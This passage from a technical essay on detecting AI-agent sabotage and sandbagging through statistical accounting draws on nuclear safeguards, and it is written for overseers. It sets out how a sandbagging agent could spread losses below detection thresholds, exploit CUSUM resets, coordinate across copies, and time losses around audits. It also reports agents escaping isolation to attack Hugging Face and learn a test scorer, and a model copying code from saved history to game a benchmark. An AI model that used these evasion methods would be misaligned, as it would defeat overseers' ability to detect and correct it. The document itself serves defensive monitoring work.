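| 10,000 | 164σ | 0.016σ | 839σ | 0.084σ |
| 1,000,000 | 1,645σ | 0.0016σ | 82,000σ | 0.082σ |

If all the error is random, the agent has to take a smaller share of each task as the record gets longer, although the total it can take keeps growing. With a persistent error, the share stops shrinking at about 0.08σ.

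The law also gives the number of tasks over which an agent can spread a loss before the overseer can no longer meet its detection goal. For a 95% chance of detection, the total loss over n tasks must be at least 3.29σ√n. The overseer therefore has that chance of detecting a loss of 50σ only if the agent takes it within 231 tasks. If the agent spreads it over 10,000 tasks, the chance is 13%.

A similar law holds in covert communication, where a sender hides a message in the noise of a channel. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) shows that in n uses of the channel, the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while a warden who monitors the channel can do little better than guess whether a message is being sent. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, for large n either the warden is almost certain to detect the transmission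 or the receiver can't read it reliably.

The closest result to siphoning concerns stolen computing time. *Covert Cycle Stealing in a Single FIFO Server* (Jiang, Nain and Towsley, 2020) considers an owner who sends jobs to a server and a thief who sometimes slips in a job when the server falls idle. The owner observes a series of busy periods, the stretches between one idle spell and the next. If job lengths vary exponentially and the thief's jobs are on average less than twice as long as the owner's, the thief can hide a number of jobs that grows like √n over n busy periods. If the thief's jobs are longer, the number grows more slowly. At four times the length it grows like the fourth root of n, so 10,000 times as many busy periods allow only ten times as many stolen jobs. A single very long stolen job can be strong evidence, because it can cause a delay that the owner's own jobs almost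 never would. So an overseer whose honest jobs rarely run long has an advantage that the formula for normal errors leaves out.

The law doesn't protect an overseer who is uncertain about the baseline. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) explains that a warden who doesn't know the channel's normal statistics has to allow for a mixture of possibilities, and the sender can then transmit at a constant rate without detection. Persistent error in a baseline has the same effect. The paper also describes a friendly jammer, a helper who adds random noise to make the warden less certain. If the overseer estimates σ from the agent's current record, the agent could add similar noise by making its honest work more erratic. The overseer should instead estimate σ from a trusted reference period and investigate any increase.

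### What an AI agent knows about the test

The operator of a nuclear plant measures the material and keeps the books, so it knows each balance at least as early as the inspector does. The overseer of an AI agent can keep the agent from seeing its residuals at all, and has good reason to.

An agent that could read the running sum over 10,000 tasks could adjust its sabotage to stop just short of the threshold, causing a total loss averaging about 167σ. It would trigger an alarm only in the 5% of cases in which an honest agent would also trigger one. By comparison, an agent that caused a total loss of 164σ without seeing the sum would have a 50% chance of being detected.

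CUSUM has a worse weakness, because when an agent does unusually well, the test resets to zero and discards the rest of the surplus. If the agent knew the current value of C, the baseline for its task and how well it was doing, it could waste exactly the surplus that the test was about to discard. C would then follow the same path as for an honest agent, so the sabotage would cause no additional alarms. With the allowance of 0.05σ in the running example, the agent could waste about 0.05σ per task indefinitely, or 500σ over 10,000 tasks. A test on the plain sum would catch this with certainty, because the recorded residuals would add up to at least 500σ and the threshold is 164σ. The overseer should therefore run such a test alongside CUSUM and keep the baselines and running totals where the agent can't read them.

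An agent that can't see the record does less well against CUSUM. If it takes the same amount from every task, its best rate is about 0.02σ per task. At that rate, it triggers an alarm after about 7,000 tasks on average, having taken about 140σ.

The agent may also not know σ, the size of the overseer's errors. The square-root law for covert communication holds only if the sender knows a lower bound on the warden's noise. Without that bound, the amount the sender can safely transmit grows more slowly than √n. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know σ has to assume a low value or accept a greater risk of detection. This is a reason to keep the error budget secret, although secrecy gives up some of the deterrence from announcing the test.

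The overseer can also hide the date of the test. An agent that expects a test at task 10,000 can take 0.016σ from every task. If the test might come at any time, the agent has to keep its total below 1.645σ√n throughout, so it must take less from each task as the record grows, from about 0.08σ at task 100 to 0.008σ at task 10,000. This is no longer the worst-case pattern, because an overseer who expected it and gave the early tasks more weight would have an 82% chance of detecting it by task 10,000, instead of 50%.

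Avenhaus and Krieger make a related distinction between inspections that the operator can observe and those it can't, such as remote surveillance. An operator that can see inspectors come and go can time a violation around their visits. An agent that recognises an audit could do the same, so the overseer should make data collection for the test look no different from ordinary work.

An agent's lack of memory and imprecise control over its losses offer less protection than they seem to. Many agents start each task with no memory of the last, so they can't follow a plan that depends on a running total. When tasks are alike, however, an agent can produce the worst-case pattern without memory if it has a fixed tendency to waste a little effort on every task. The agent might find it hard to control such a small loss, since Gan and colleagues' prompted models missed their target scores by wide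 margins. But their trained model came within about two percentage points, and errors around the target mostly average out over thousands of tasks.

When an agent causes a constant loss from the first task, the overseer gains most from reducing the persistent error, b. Over 10,000 tasks, cutting b from 0.05σ to 0.02σ lowers the total loss at which the test has a 50% chance of detection from 839σ to 368σ.

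## Combining evidence across many agents

A developer can run hundreds of copies of one model at the same time, each with its own tasks, so a model that sabotages its work can spread the loss over copies as well as over time. *Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues, published by UK AISI) found that attacks spread over several agents weaken monitors that watch one agent at a time. An overseer who keeps accounts has to decide whether to pool the copies' records or test each copy separately. The better choice depends on how many copies take part in the sabotage and how closely the copies' errors are related.

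### Pooled and separate tests

Suppose 100 copies complete 100 tasks each, every copy loses 0.1σ per task, and all the errors are independent. A test on one copy with a 5% false alarm rate has a 26% chance of detecting the sabotage. The pooled record covers 10,000 tasks, so the total loss is 1,000σ and the standard deviation of the total random error is 100σ. The loss is therefore ten standard deviations, which the same test is almost certain to detect.

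Suppose only one copy sabotages its work. The total loss is 10σ, but the pooled error is still 100σ, because the 99 honest copies add noise but no loss. The pooled test raises an alarm 6% of the time, hardly more often than for an honest fleet.

Separate tests avoid this dilution but create a multiple-comparisons problem. If the overseer tests each copy at the 5% level, about five honest copies in 100 set off an alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, which leaves 0.05% per copy and raises the threshold from 1.645 to 3.29 standard deviations. The saboteur's loss is one standard deviation of its own record, so the test of that record detects the sabotage with probability Φ(1 − 3.29), or about 1%.

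The pooled test's 6% is no real advantage over this 1%, because most of those alarms would have happened anyway. The separate tests also raise an alarm about some copy 6% of the time, usually the wrong one.

Longer records help the separate tests much more than the pooled one when saboteurs are rare. In this table, the figures for separate tests are the chance of catching at least one saboteur:

| Saboteurs among 100 copies | Pooled, 100 tasks each | Separate, 100 tasks each | Pooled, 2,500 tasks each | Separate, 2,500 tasks each |
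|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1% | 13% | 96% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30 | 91% | 28% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100 | over 99% | 67% | over 99% | over 99% |

The figures for 2,500 tasks also apply to 100 tasks with a loss of 0.5σ each, because a loss five times as large has the same effect as 25 times as many tasks. To have a 95% chance of catching a lone saboteur that takes 0.1σ per task, separate tests need about 2,440 tasks per copy, while the pooled test needs about 108,000 per copy.

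The pooled test is still valuable because, as with a loss spread over time, an adversary can't weaken it by dividing the same total differently among the copies. In the fleet with 100 tasks per copy, it has a 95% chance of detecting a total loss of 329σ. If one copy causes all of that loss, its own test will certainly detect it, but if all 100 copies cause equal shares, the separate tests have only a 14% chance of catching any of them. An overseer who doesn't know how the loss is divided should run both kinds of test and split the permitted false alarm rate between them.

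### Grouping related copies

Saboteurs may have something in common, such as a model version, a type of task or a client. Suppose the 100 copies are split evenly among ten model versions, and all ten copies of one version lose 0.1σ per task. After 100 tasks each, the test that pools all the copies has a 26% chance of detecting this, and the separate tests have a 10% chance. If the overseer pools the records within each version and corrects for ten tests, the chance rises to 72%.

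Grouping works only if the saboteurs are concentrated in particular groups. If each version contains one saboteur, the same ten tests have about an 11% chance of detecting the sabotage. The overseer could also group the copies by task type and by client, with ten groups each. Correcting for 30 tests instead of ten lowers the chance of catching the bad version from 72% to 59%, a modest reduction for covering two more ways the saboteurs could be concentrated.

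Grouping also protects against misleading comparisons between unlike records. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, analysed brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others at 15,443 locations. A single analysis of all the locations found 198 significant differences, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When Efron analysed the halves separately, the front had 281 and the back had none. Measurements in the back ran lower overall, so the combined analysis flagged too many locations in the back and too few in the front. An overseer who used one estimate of normal variation for both routine coding and open-ended research could make the same mistake.

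### Higher criticism

In a very large fleet, the saboteurs may be too few for the pooled test to detect and too cautious for their individual tests to flag, and they may share no label that the overseer could group them by. In this case, the overseer can use higher criticism, which tests whether the fleet has more mildly suspicious records than chance would produce.

Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, trace higher criticism to a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young scientist runs 250 tests and is delighted that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is higher than chance would explain. Donoho and Jin's version runs this test at many significance levels and uses the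 most surprising result.

The overseer first calculates a p-value for each copy, which is the chance that an honest copy would show a shortfall at least as large. After sorting the N p-values from smallest to largest, the overseer gives the i-th one, pᵢ, a score:

> scoreᵢ = √N × (i/N − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

The test statistic is the highest score among the smaller half of the p-values. Donoho and Jin often recommend skipping p-values below 1/N, which can make the statistic erratic. With that change, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 3.17 for 1,000 records and 3.30 for 125,000.

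Suppose the eighth-smallest p-value among 1,000 copies is 0.002. An honest fleet would have about two p-values that small. The score is 4.2, so the test raises an alarm, even if no copy has a p-value below 0.00005, the level that the Bonferroni correction requires.

Donoho and Jin simulated a million records in which one in a thousand was shifted by two standard deviations. This is equivalent to a fleet of a million copies in which 1,000 saboteurs each take 0.1σ from each of 400 tasks. The pooled test would detect this 64% of the time, and separate tests would catch at least one saboteur 36% of the time. The higher criticism scores with and without the shifted records were well separated over 100 repetitions. This is because an honest fleet would have about 500 records beyond the 0.05% level, give or take 22, and the saboteurs add about 98.

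Higher criticism can't identify the guilty copies, since five-sixths of those roughly 600 records belong to honest ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags individual copies and limits the expected share of honest ones among them, but Donoho and Jin note that it flags very few when each signal is this weak.

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) showed that, in large samples, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test does, without requiring the number of affected records or the size of the effect as inputs. By the large-sample theory, if sabotage shifts each task's result by 0.1σ, ten saboteurs among 10,000 copies become detectable by any test only after about 460 tasks each. With far fewer tasks, no test can do much better than guessing.

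### Watching a fleet continuously

Multiple comparisons also affect tests that run after every task. A CUSUM that averages 20,000 tasks between false alarms on one copy would raise a false alarm somewhere among 100 copies about every 200 tasks per copy. To restore the average of 20,000, the overseer has to raise the threshold from 45σ to 91σ, which increases the average delay in detecting a saboteur from 734 tasks to about 1,640.

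Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, compared ways of combining 100 simultaneous records. Some of the records shifted by one standard deviation, and each rule averaged about 5,000 time steps between false alarms. The average detection delays, in time steps, included these:

| Rule | 1 record changed | 10 changed | 100 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the highest score | 25.5 | 12.6 | 7.2 |
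| Add up the CUSUM scores | 53.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Add up scores after discounting low ones | 26.8 | 6.4 | 1.1 |

A rule that discounts low scores performs nearly as well as the highest-score rule when one record changes, and better than both other rules when many do. An overseer who can't guess how many copies will sabotage their work should therefore prefer such a rule. Detecting a loss of 0.1σ would take very roughly 100 times as long as detecting these shifts.

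Deciding which copies have changed takes more evidence than deciding that something has changed somewhere. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that when a monitor raises its first alarm on an honest fleet, every copy it flags is innocent, however late the alarm comes. They therefore allow the expected share of innocent copies among those flagged to grow with the expected length of monitoring. Their procedure runs an e-detector on each copy and lowers the threshold when several copies look suspicious. With 100 copies, a limit of 10,000 tasks each and a 5% error budget, a single copy must score 20 million to be flagged alone. Ten copies can be flagged together once each scores 2 million, which saves about 460 tasks in the running example.

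### When copies fail together

The calculations so far assume that the copies' errors are independent, but copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. If the baseline overestimates what the model can do on some kind of task, it overestimates every copy, and adding copies doesn't average out the error.

Let this shared error have a standard deviation of b = 0.05σ per task. After 100 tasks each, the copies' totals have a correlation of 0.2. For K copies with correlation ρ, the pooled record is only as informative as a smaller number of independent copies:

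> effective number of copies = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2 between copies, 100 copies provide about as much evidence as five independent ones. If all 100 sabotage their work, the pooled test has a 62% chance of detecting it, whereas detection would be nearly certain if the copies were independent. An overseer who ignored the correlation and kept the threshold meant for independent copies would accuse an honest fleet 37% of the time.

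Comparing each copy with the fleet's average removes the shared error. If one copy in 100 sabotages 2,500 tasks, a corrected test against the uncertain baseline has an 8% chance of catching it, while a test against the fleet's average has a 95% chance. But if every copy loses 0.1σ per task, the average also falls by 0.1σ and every copy looks normal. If half do, the saboteurs appear to fall short by only 0.05σ and the honest copies appear to have improved.

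Efron's brain scans contain a similar ambiguity. Nearly all the measurements in one region were unusually high, and a separate analysis that treated this as normal for the region found nothing significant. Either the scanner or a real difference between the children could have caused the shift, and comparing locations within the region couldn't show which. Comparing agents within a fleet has the same limit, so the overseer needs a baseline from outside the fleet, such as planted tasks or the work of human experts.

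Another company's model is a less independent reference than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers on 568 questions. By the formula above, three such models provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. The correlation may be lower when copies work on different tasks.

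A related model also makes a poor grader. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company or with the same architecture, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. If all the agents in a fleet share a weakness with their grader, the resulting errors might never appear in the accounts.

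According to *E-values* (2019), the Bonferroni correction and averaging e-values both remain valid ways to combine evidence when records depend on each other. An e-value is the bettor's wealth in an e-process when the overseer looks at it. If all the copies are honest, each e-value has an expected value of at most one, so their average does too, however closely the copies' results are linked. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore still limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

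When the records are independent, multiplying the e-values is much more powerful than averaging them, as *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (2023) explains. If all 100 copies lose 0.1σ per task, the product reaches 20 after about six tasks per copy, and the average takes about 300. If only one copy is a saboteur, averaging works better. The average reaches 20 after about 1,500 tasks per copy, when the saboteur's own e-value reaches 2,000, but the product keeps shrinking because of the 99 honest records. *E-detectors* notes that averaging also works for e-detectors, so an overseer can use it to monitor a fleet for sabotage that starts late.

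Averaging doesn't correct a baseline that is too high for every copy. As with a single agent, the overseer has to bet at odds that allow for the error, which slows detection.

### Agents that communicate

Copies can also become dependent by talking to one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how this happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified vulnerability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

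The agents' decisions to attack were far from independent. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board before the attack grew. About 20% were taking part when one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, over 90% had joined. These agents had all found the board, so the figures don't show how the rest of the fleet would have behaved. But an overseer who relied on the correlation between agents measured while they were isolated would have badly underestimated how correlated they became once in contact.

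About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model. They often understood one another's cryptic messages at once, which METR suggests may be because similar models working on similar tasks already share much of the context. Copies that share a tendency to sabotage might need even less communication, since each could act on its own.

The agents also divided the work unevenly. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others, and a few recruited agents whose budgets were nearly spent to do this. A group that sabotaged its work this way could concentrate the losses in a few copies and leave the rest with clean records. If the overseer replaced only the copies with bad records, the agents directing them would remain. Keeping an account for each task type might help find such a group, since the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those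 with impossible tasks.

METR's evidence is limited because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and those agents made errors that took time to find. The evidence also comes from agents that were trying to cheat on a test rather than to sabotage useful work, and METR did not run an accounting test on them.

The incident also included a fall in activity that was probably innocent. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, and METR thinks an external process probably shut them down. A pooled account of their output would have shown a large loss, but comparing the stopped agents with one another would have shown nothing unusual.

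## Answering an alarm and testing the system with planted losses

An alarm, like the one the sudden stop on July 12 would have caused, means only that the accounts don't balance, so the overseer still has to find out why.

### Base rates and a second measurement

Suppose 1% of a company's 10,000 agents sabotage their work, and the company uses a test with a 95% chance of detecting sabotage and a 5% false alarm rate. The test raises an alarm on 95 of the 100 saboteurs and on 495 of the 9,900 honest agents, so only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are for saboteurs. If 0.1% of the agents were saboteurs, the share would be 2%.

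The same calculation in odds shows how to improve on this:

> odds after an alarm = odds before × detection probability / false alarm rate

The odds of sabotage start at 1 to 99, and the alarm multiplies them by 95/5, or 19. A second alarm, from a test with the same error rates, multiplies them by 19 again if the two tests' errors are independent. The odds are then 361 to 99, a probability of 78%. But if the second test uses the same faulty baseline, it may flag half of the honest agents that the first test flagged. A second alarm then multiplies the odds by only 95/50, or 1.9, and the probability of sabotage is 27%.

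Testing the agent on new tasks removes the effect of chance but not an error in the baseline. In the running example, an honest agent that sets off the alarm at task 1,082 has recorded a total shortfall of 68σ on average, all by chance. Over the next 1,082 tasks, its expected shortfall is zero, while a saboteur's is 108σ. To correct a baseline error, the overseer needs a different baseline, grader or meter.

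Even two independent measurements can't reveal the cause of a real shortfall. Suppose 300 of the honest agents have a software fault that causes the same loss as sabotage. After two alarms, about 385 agents remain under suspicion: 90 saboteurs, 271 agents with the fault and 24 with no real shortfall that triggered both alarms by chance. About 94% of these agents have a real shortfall, but only 23% are saboteurs.

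### Three nuclear alarms

At THORP, the British reprocessing plant, nobody connected the first weak signal in the accounts with an independent measurement that could have confirmed it. A pipe had cracked from metal fatigue because the tank it fed could move, and solution was leaking into a sealed cell. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the operator's inquiry, the difference between the material shipped to the plant and the material measured there was 0.59% in August 2004, slightly outside the normal range of ±0.45%. On 28 August, a sample from the sump under the tanks contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, although the sump should have been clean. The laboratory faxed the result because its computer link was down, and nobody entered it into the system until around the time the operator discovered the leak.

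The first clear alarm came on 17 March 2005, when the accounts for the next batch of fuel showed a difference of 3%. An independent check confirmed the figure, but staff attributed the difference to an error in a complex calculation and kept the plant running. In mid-April, final figures for two other batches showed differences of 3.9% and 9%. The operator then ordered a camera inspection, which was delayed until after a weekend because operations managers did not know why it had been ordered. The inspection found the solution on 20 April, 34 days after the first clear alarm.

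Staff had learned to ignore other warnings too. According to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), the sump's level gauge gave more than 100 spurious alarms in nine months, and operators investigated two of them. By the end, the gauge showed a normal level while the cell held 83,000 litres. Livens and Bodel note in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that, under the plant's safety case, such a leak was supposed to be detected within days. The accounts were never meant to monitor the plant, and could take over a month to complete after a batch.

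Engineers at the Tokai fuel plant in Japan correctly suspected early on that the plutonium discrepancy came from powder stuck to the equipment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* reports that they noticed the build-up soon after the plant opened in October 1988. The designers had expected about 1.5 kg in each of the 17 glove boxes, the sealed chambers in which technicians handle the material. By 1994, three boxes together held about 43 kg.

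The operator and the IAEA did measure a second time. Abedin-Zadeh, Miller and colleagues (1990), in *Holdup Counters for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility*, describe neutron counters they built to measure the plutonium inside the boxes. But the counters were too imprecise to rule out a theft. According to Lyman, the IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, and the operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public in May 1994. The operator announced the result of the clean-up in November 1996, eight years after the plant opened.

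The separate reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger shortfall. By September 2002, it had measured 206 kg less plutonium than power stations calculated they had sent it since 1977, about 3% of the total. The IAEA agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the plant's liquid waste, and by 1998 it had found that the waste did not match the operator's declarations (UN News, *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, 2003). Japan did not correct its accounts until five years later.

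*核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report by Japan's science ministry (MEXT), explains the correction. About 106 kg had gone into liquid waste by a route that bypassed the measuring tank. Another 29 kg had decayed radioactively before reaching that tank, and 12 kg had stuck to discarded fuel casings. That left 59 kg, which the ministry considered consistent with errors in measurement and calculation. The IAEA endorsed the revised figures, and the ministry conceded that the correction had taken too long.

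Lyman questions how the ministry could derive such precise figures from material so hard to measure. The remaining 59 kg is more than seven times the IAEA's significant quantity, so the accounts alone could not rule out theft, and the ministry also relied on cameras and inspections. All three corrections reduced the shortfall, and investigators who stop once the remainder looks acceptable may miss errors that would increase it. An overseer can reduce this risk by listing the possible errors that would increase or decrease the shortfall before measuring any of them.

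### An order of inquiry

When an AI agent triggers an alarm, the overseer should first save copies of the agent, its logs, the baseline and the software settings. The overseer should then start with the quickest checks, which may explain the alarm within a day. The alarm should be kept secret from the agent, because otherwise the agent could work honestly until the inquiry ended and make the shortfall look like bad luck.

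The first step after an alarm is to check the meters. For the GPU-hour ledger, the overseer can run a job of known length and see whether the log and the idle meter record it correctly. For work quality, graders can mark old reference work again without knowing its earlier scores. If they now give the same work lower marks, the grading standard has changed. The THORP gauge is a reason to test even a meter whose readings look normal.

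If the meters work, the overseer should re-measure a random sample of the agent's past work with an independent grader or clock. Using past work prevents the agent from improving its results in response to the inquiry. The overseer should also recalculate the shortfall with a second baseline.

A shortfall that survives these checks may come from a change in the tasks or the software. It probably began near the last task at which the CUSUM running total was zero. For a loss of 0.1σ per task, that estimate can be wrong by hundreds of tasks, so several software updates may fall within the possible period. The overseer can test each update by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. If performance recovers with the old version, the update probably caused the loss. To check whether a change in the mix of tasks caused the loss, the overseer can give the agent a set of tasks from before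 the change.

The next step is to see where the shortfall falls. Suppose half of the 1,082 tasks in the running example are safety research, and the agent loses 0.2σ on each of those and nothing on the rest. The average loss is still 0.1σ. The difference between the two kinds of work is 0.2σ, with a standard error of:

> σ√(1/541 + 1/541) = 0.061σ

A test for lower performance on safety work therefore has a 95% chance of detecting the difference. Any baseline error that affects both kinds of work equally cancels out. But safety research may be harder to predict, which is why Anthropic did not trust a comparison of this kind. The overseer can instead compare how much performance on each kind of work has changed since a trusted period. With equally long records from both periods, this takes about twice as many tasks.

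The overseer can get stronger evidence from an experiment. It takes tasks that could plausibly serve either safety research or an ordinary product, such as speeding up a training program, and randomly chooses which purpose to give the agent for each task. Failures caused by inability or software faults should not depend on the stated purpose. If the agent's performance consistently differs between the two purposes, the overseer would still need to check the wording of the prompts, because small changes in a prompt can affect an honest model's performance.

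### Comparing records with Hodoscope

The accounts can show which tasks fell short but not what the agent did in them. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool that helps a person find unusual behaviour without deciding in advance what to look for. It splits each agent's record into single actions, and a language model summarises each action without the details of the task. The tool then places similar summaries close together on a two-dimensional map and calculates, at each point:

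> difference = density of one group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

A reviewer reads examples from the areas where this difference is largest. On Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite deleted code, one such area contained cases of the model MiniMax-M2.5 finding the original code in the project's saved history and copying it. After the maintainers removed that history, the model's score fell from 50% to 19%.

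Zhong and colleagues also tested how quickly the tool led reviewers to known misbehaviour in three sets of records. On average, a reviewer who followed its suggested order would reach a confirmed case within the first four actions, compared with 6 to 91 in random order, a 6- to 23-fold reduction in effort. An AI judge was less helpful with a similar exploit on another benchmark. It classified the agent's search of the saved history as routine until the researchers gave it a report describing the problem.

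After an accounting alarm, the overseer could compare actions from before and after the shortfall began, from safety work and other work, or from copies of the agent with and without a shortfall. A cluster of actions that distinguishes one group from the other is only a lead. Zhong and colleagues designed this comparison to guide reviewers, not as a statistical test, and many differences reflect legitimate strategies. The overseer should check whether the same behaviour appears in records that were not used to find it.

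The method has found agents that cheat, but cheating usually requires distinctive actions. An agent that sandbags by choosing slightly worse ideas may run the same commands as an honest one. If every group sandbags equally, the map will show no difference between the groups.

### Telling sabotage from other causes

If the cause is still unknown, the overseer can try to draw out hidden ability, for example by training a copy of the agent on correct solutions. This comes late because it is expensive and the results need careful comparison with an honest model. By then, the overseer should have evidence on when the shortfall began, where it falls and what removes it:

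| Cause | Likely start | Where the shortfall falls | What may remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Any time, including the first task | Sometimes on work with a particular purpose | Training on a few correct solutions |
| Inability | The first task, or when tasks become harder | On the hardest tasks | Extensive training |
| Drift, a gradual unintended change in tasks or behaviour | Gradually | On the tasks or habits that changed | Restoring the old tasks or instructions |
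| Software fault | At an update or change of settings | Wherever the agent uses the faulty part | Restoring the old version |

A careful saboteur could imitate any of the innocent patterns, for example by failing mainly on hard tasks or by starting just after an update. Evidence that performance depends on a task's purpose is therefore strong evidence of sabotage, but the absence of such evidence is only weak evidence of innocence. Finding an innocent fault doesn't clear the agent unless the fault is large enough to explain the whole shortfall.

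It may be impossible to tell a sandbagging agent from a baseline that is slightly too high when the shortfall has been constant since the first task, affects all work equally and comes with no unusual actions. Training a copy of the agent on correct solutions might settle the question, but not if nobody can supply those solutions or if honest models improve just as much.

The company should decide in advance how long an inquiry may last. At 50 tasks a day, the saboteur in the running example causes a loss of 5σ a day. If a further loss of 50σ would matter, the inquiry has ten days from the alarm before losses reach that level. An inquiry as slow as the one at THORP would allow a further loss of 170σ. When time runs out, the company can move the agent to less important work or give part of its work to another model without first reaching a verdict of sabotage.

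### Planting known losses

A company can test whether its accounts detect losses by deliberately causing some. For nuclear plants, Burr and colleagues propose simulating losses instead. They would use real plant data to estimate how residuals behave when nobody steals anything, then simulate the effects of misuse on the same data. The share of simulated thefts that set off an alarm estimates the detection probability.

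For AI agents, the overseer can take the record of a trusted period and add 0.1σ to the residual of every task after a randomly chosen date. This takes almost no effort and can be repeated thousands of times. It checks the statistics, including whether the errors are independent, but not the meters or the people who respond to an alarm.

A live trial covers those too. A trusted employee could run an unapproved job of 1,344 GPU-hours in one week, the significant loss from the earlier example. If the error budget is right, a loss of that size sets off the alarm more than 99% of the time, so a single miss would suggest a fault in the meters or the procedure. The employee could also add false hours to approved jobs to test the checks on the log. To test whether the system detects sandbagging, the company could secretly replace some of the agent's work with slightly worse work, then restore the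 original before anyone uses it.

At THORP, staff explained away an alarm from the accounts, a failure that a computer simulation would not have revealed. The tests should therefore include the investigators, who should not know which alarms are trials. One person outside the investigation should keep a sealed list of the planted losses and open it only after the investigators have reached a conclusion. Otherwise the investigators may dismiss a real loss as another exercise. The company also needs periods with no planted loss, to measure how often investigators accuse an honest agent.

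A few successes prove little. If the system detects every one of n planted losses, the company can be 95% confident that its detection probability is at least:

> 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 successes out of 20, this is 86%. Showing that the probability is at least 95% takes 59 successes in a row. In the running example, 59 trials of 1,082 tasks each would use about 64,000 tasks and sacrifice 6,400σ of work. A company would therefore use simulations for most of the statistical testing and save live trials for testing the meters and the staff.

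Repeated trials with one baseline also hide its persistent error, because in long trials the system will usually detect almost every planted loss or almost none. To measure the average detection probability, the company would have to build several baselines independently and plant losses against each.

### A simulated gradual drift

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, planted a gradual change in an agent's behaviour and compared two ways of detecting it. The agent ran on real agent software, but a script replaced the language model and chose tools at preset rates. For the first 50 steps, the agent chose safe tools 75% of the time. Over the next 200 steps, that share fell steadily to 15% as the agent shifted mostly to moderate-risk tools, and it delegated work through longer chains.

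One monitor checked each action against fixed rules. The other kept a frozen profile of the first 50 steps and calculated a score from how far the mix of tools had moved from that profile, how risky the tools were on average, and how much the length of the delegation chains had changed. In six runs, the score crossed its alarm threshold 126 steps after the drift began, give or take 8, while the rule checks never raised an alarm.

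The rules could not have caught the drift, because Fernandez designed it to stay within them. The experiment therefore illustrates that a series of permitted actions can add up to a large change, but it doesn't measure how often real rules would miss one. The change was also far from subtle, with the share of safe tools falling to about 37%, half its original level, by step 126 of the drift. All six runs contained drift, so they can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

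In a separate simulation, Fernandez spread a similar change over a longer run, and detection took 744 steps instead of 206. A third monitor compared the agent with its own recent history, and its signal weakened as the drift became part of that history. These results agree with the mathematics of slow losses and updated baselines, but the simulated agent was a script, which can't notice that it is being monitored. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the work, so an agent could use its normal tools to produce worse results without changing the score.

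### What planted losses miss in an adaptive agent

In a planted-loss trial, the company chooses the size, timing and method of the loss, but an adaptive agent would look for a method the company had not tried. Burr and colleagues make a similar point about combining ordinary accounts with readings from individual tanks. This approach detects abrupt losses of any kind, but it has a high chance of detecting slow thefts only along the routes that its designers specified.

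If the company uses a single test on the sum, trials with an even loss also indicate how the test would perform against an agent that adapts by making the loss uneven. This follows from the Avenhaus–Jaech theorem, so the company doesn't need separate trials for uneven losses. But the theorem assumes accurate records and a correct estimate of the errors, so it doesn't cover an agent that falsifies the log, contaminates the baseline or finds an unmetered machine.

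To test for those, the company can give a red team the full design of the accounts and ask it to cause the largest loss it can without being detected. The team could include people and models trained to evade the test. The useful results are the size of the largest hidden loss and the method used to hide it. If the team fails, the company learns only that this team could not evade the test in the time it had. A more capable model might succeed, so the company would have to repeat the exercise before relying on the accounts to monitor such a model.
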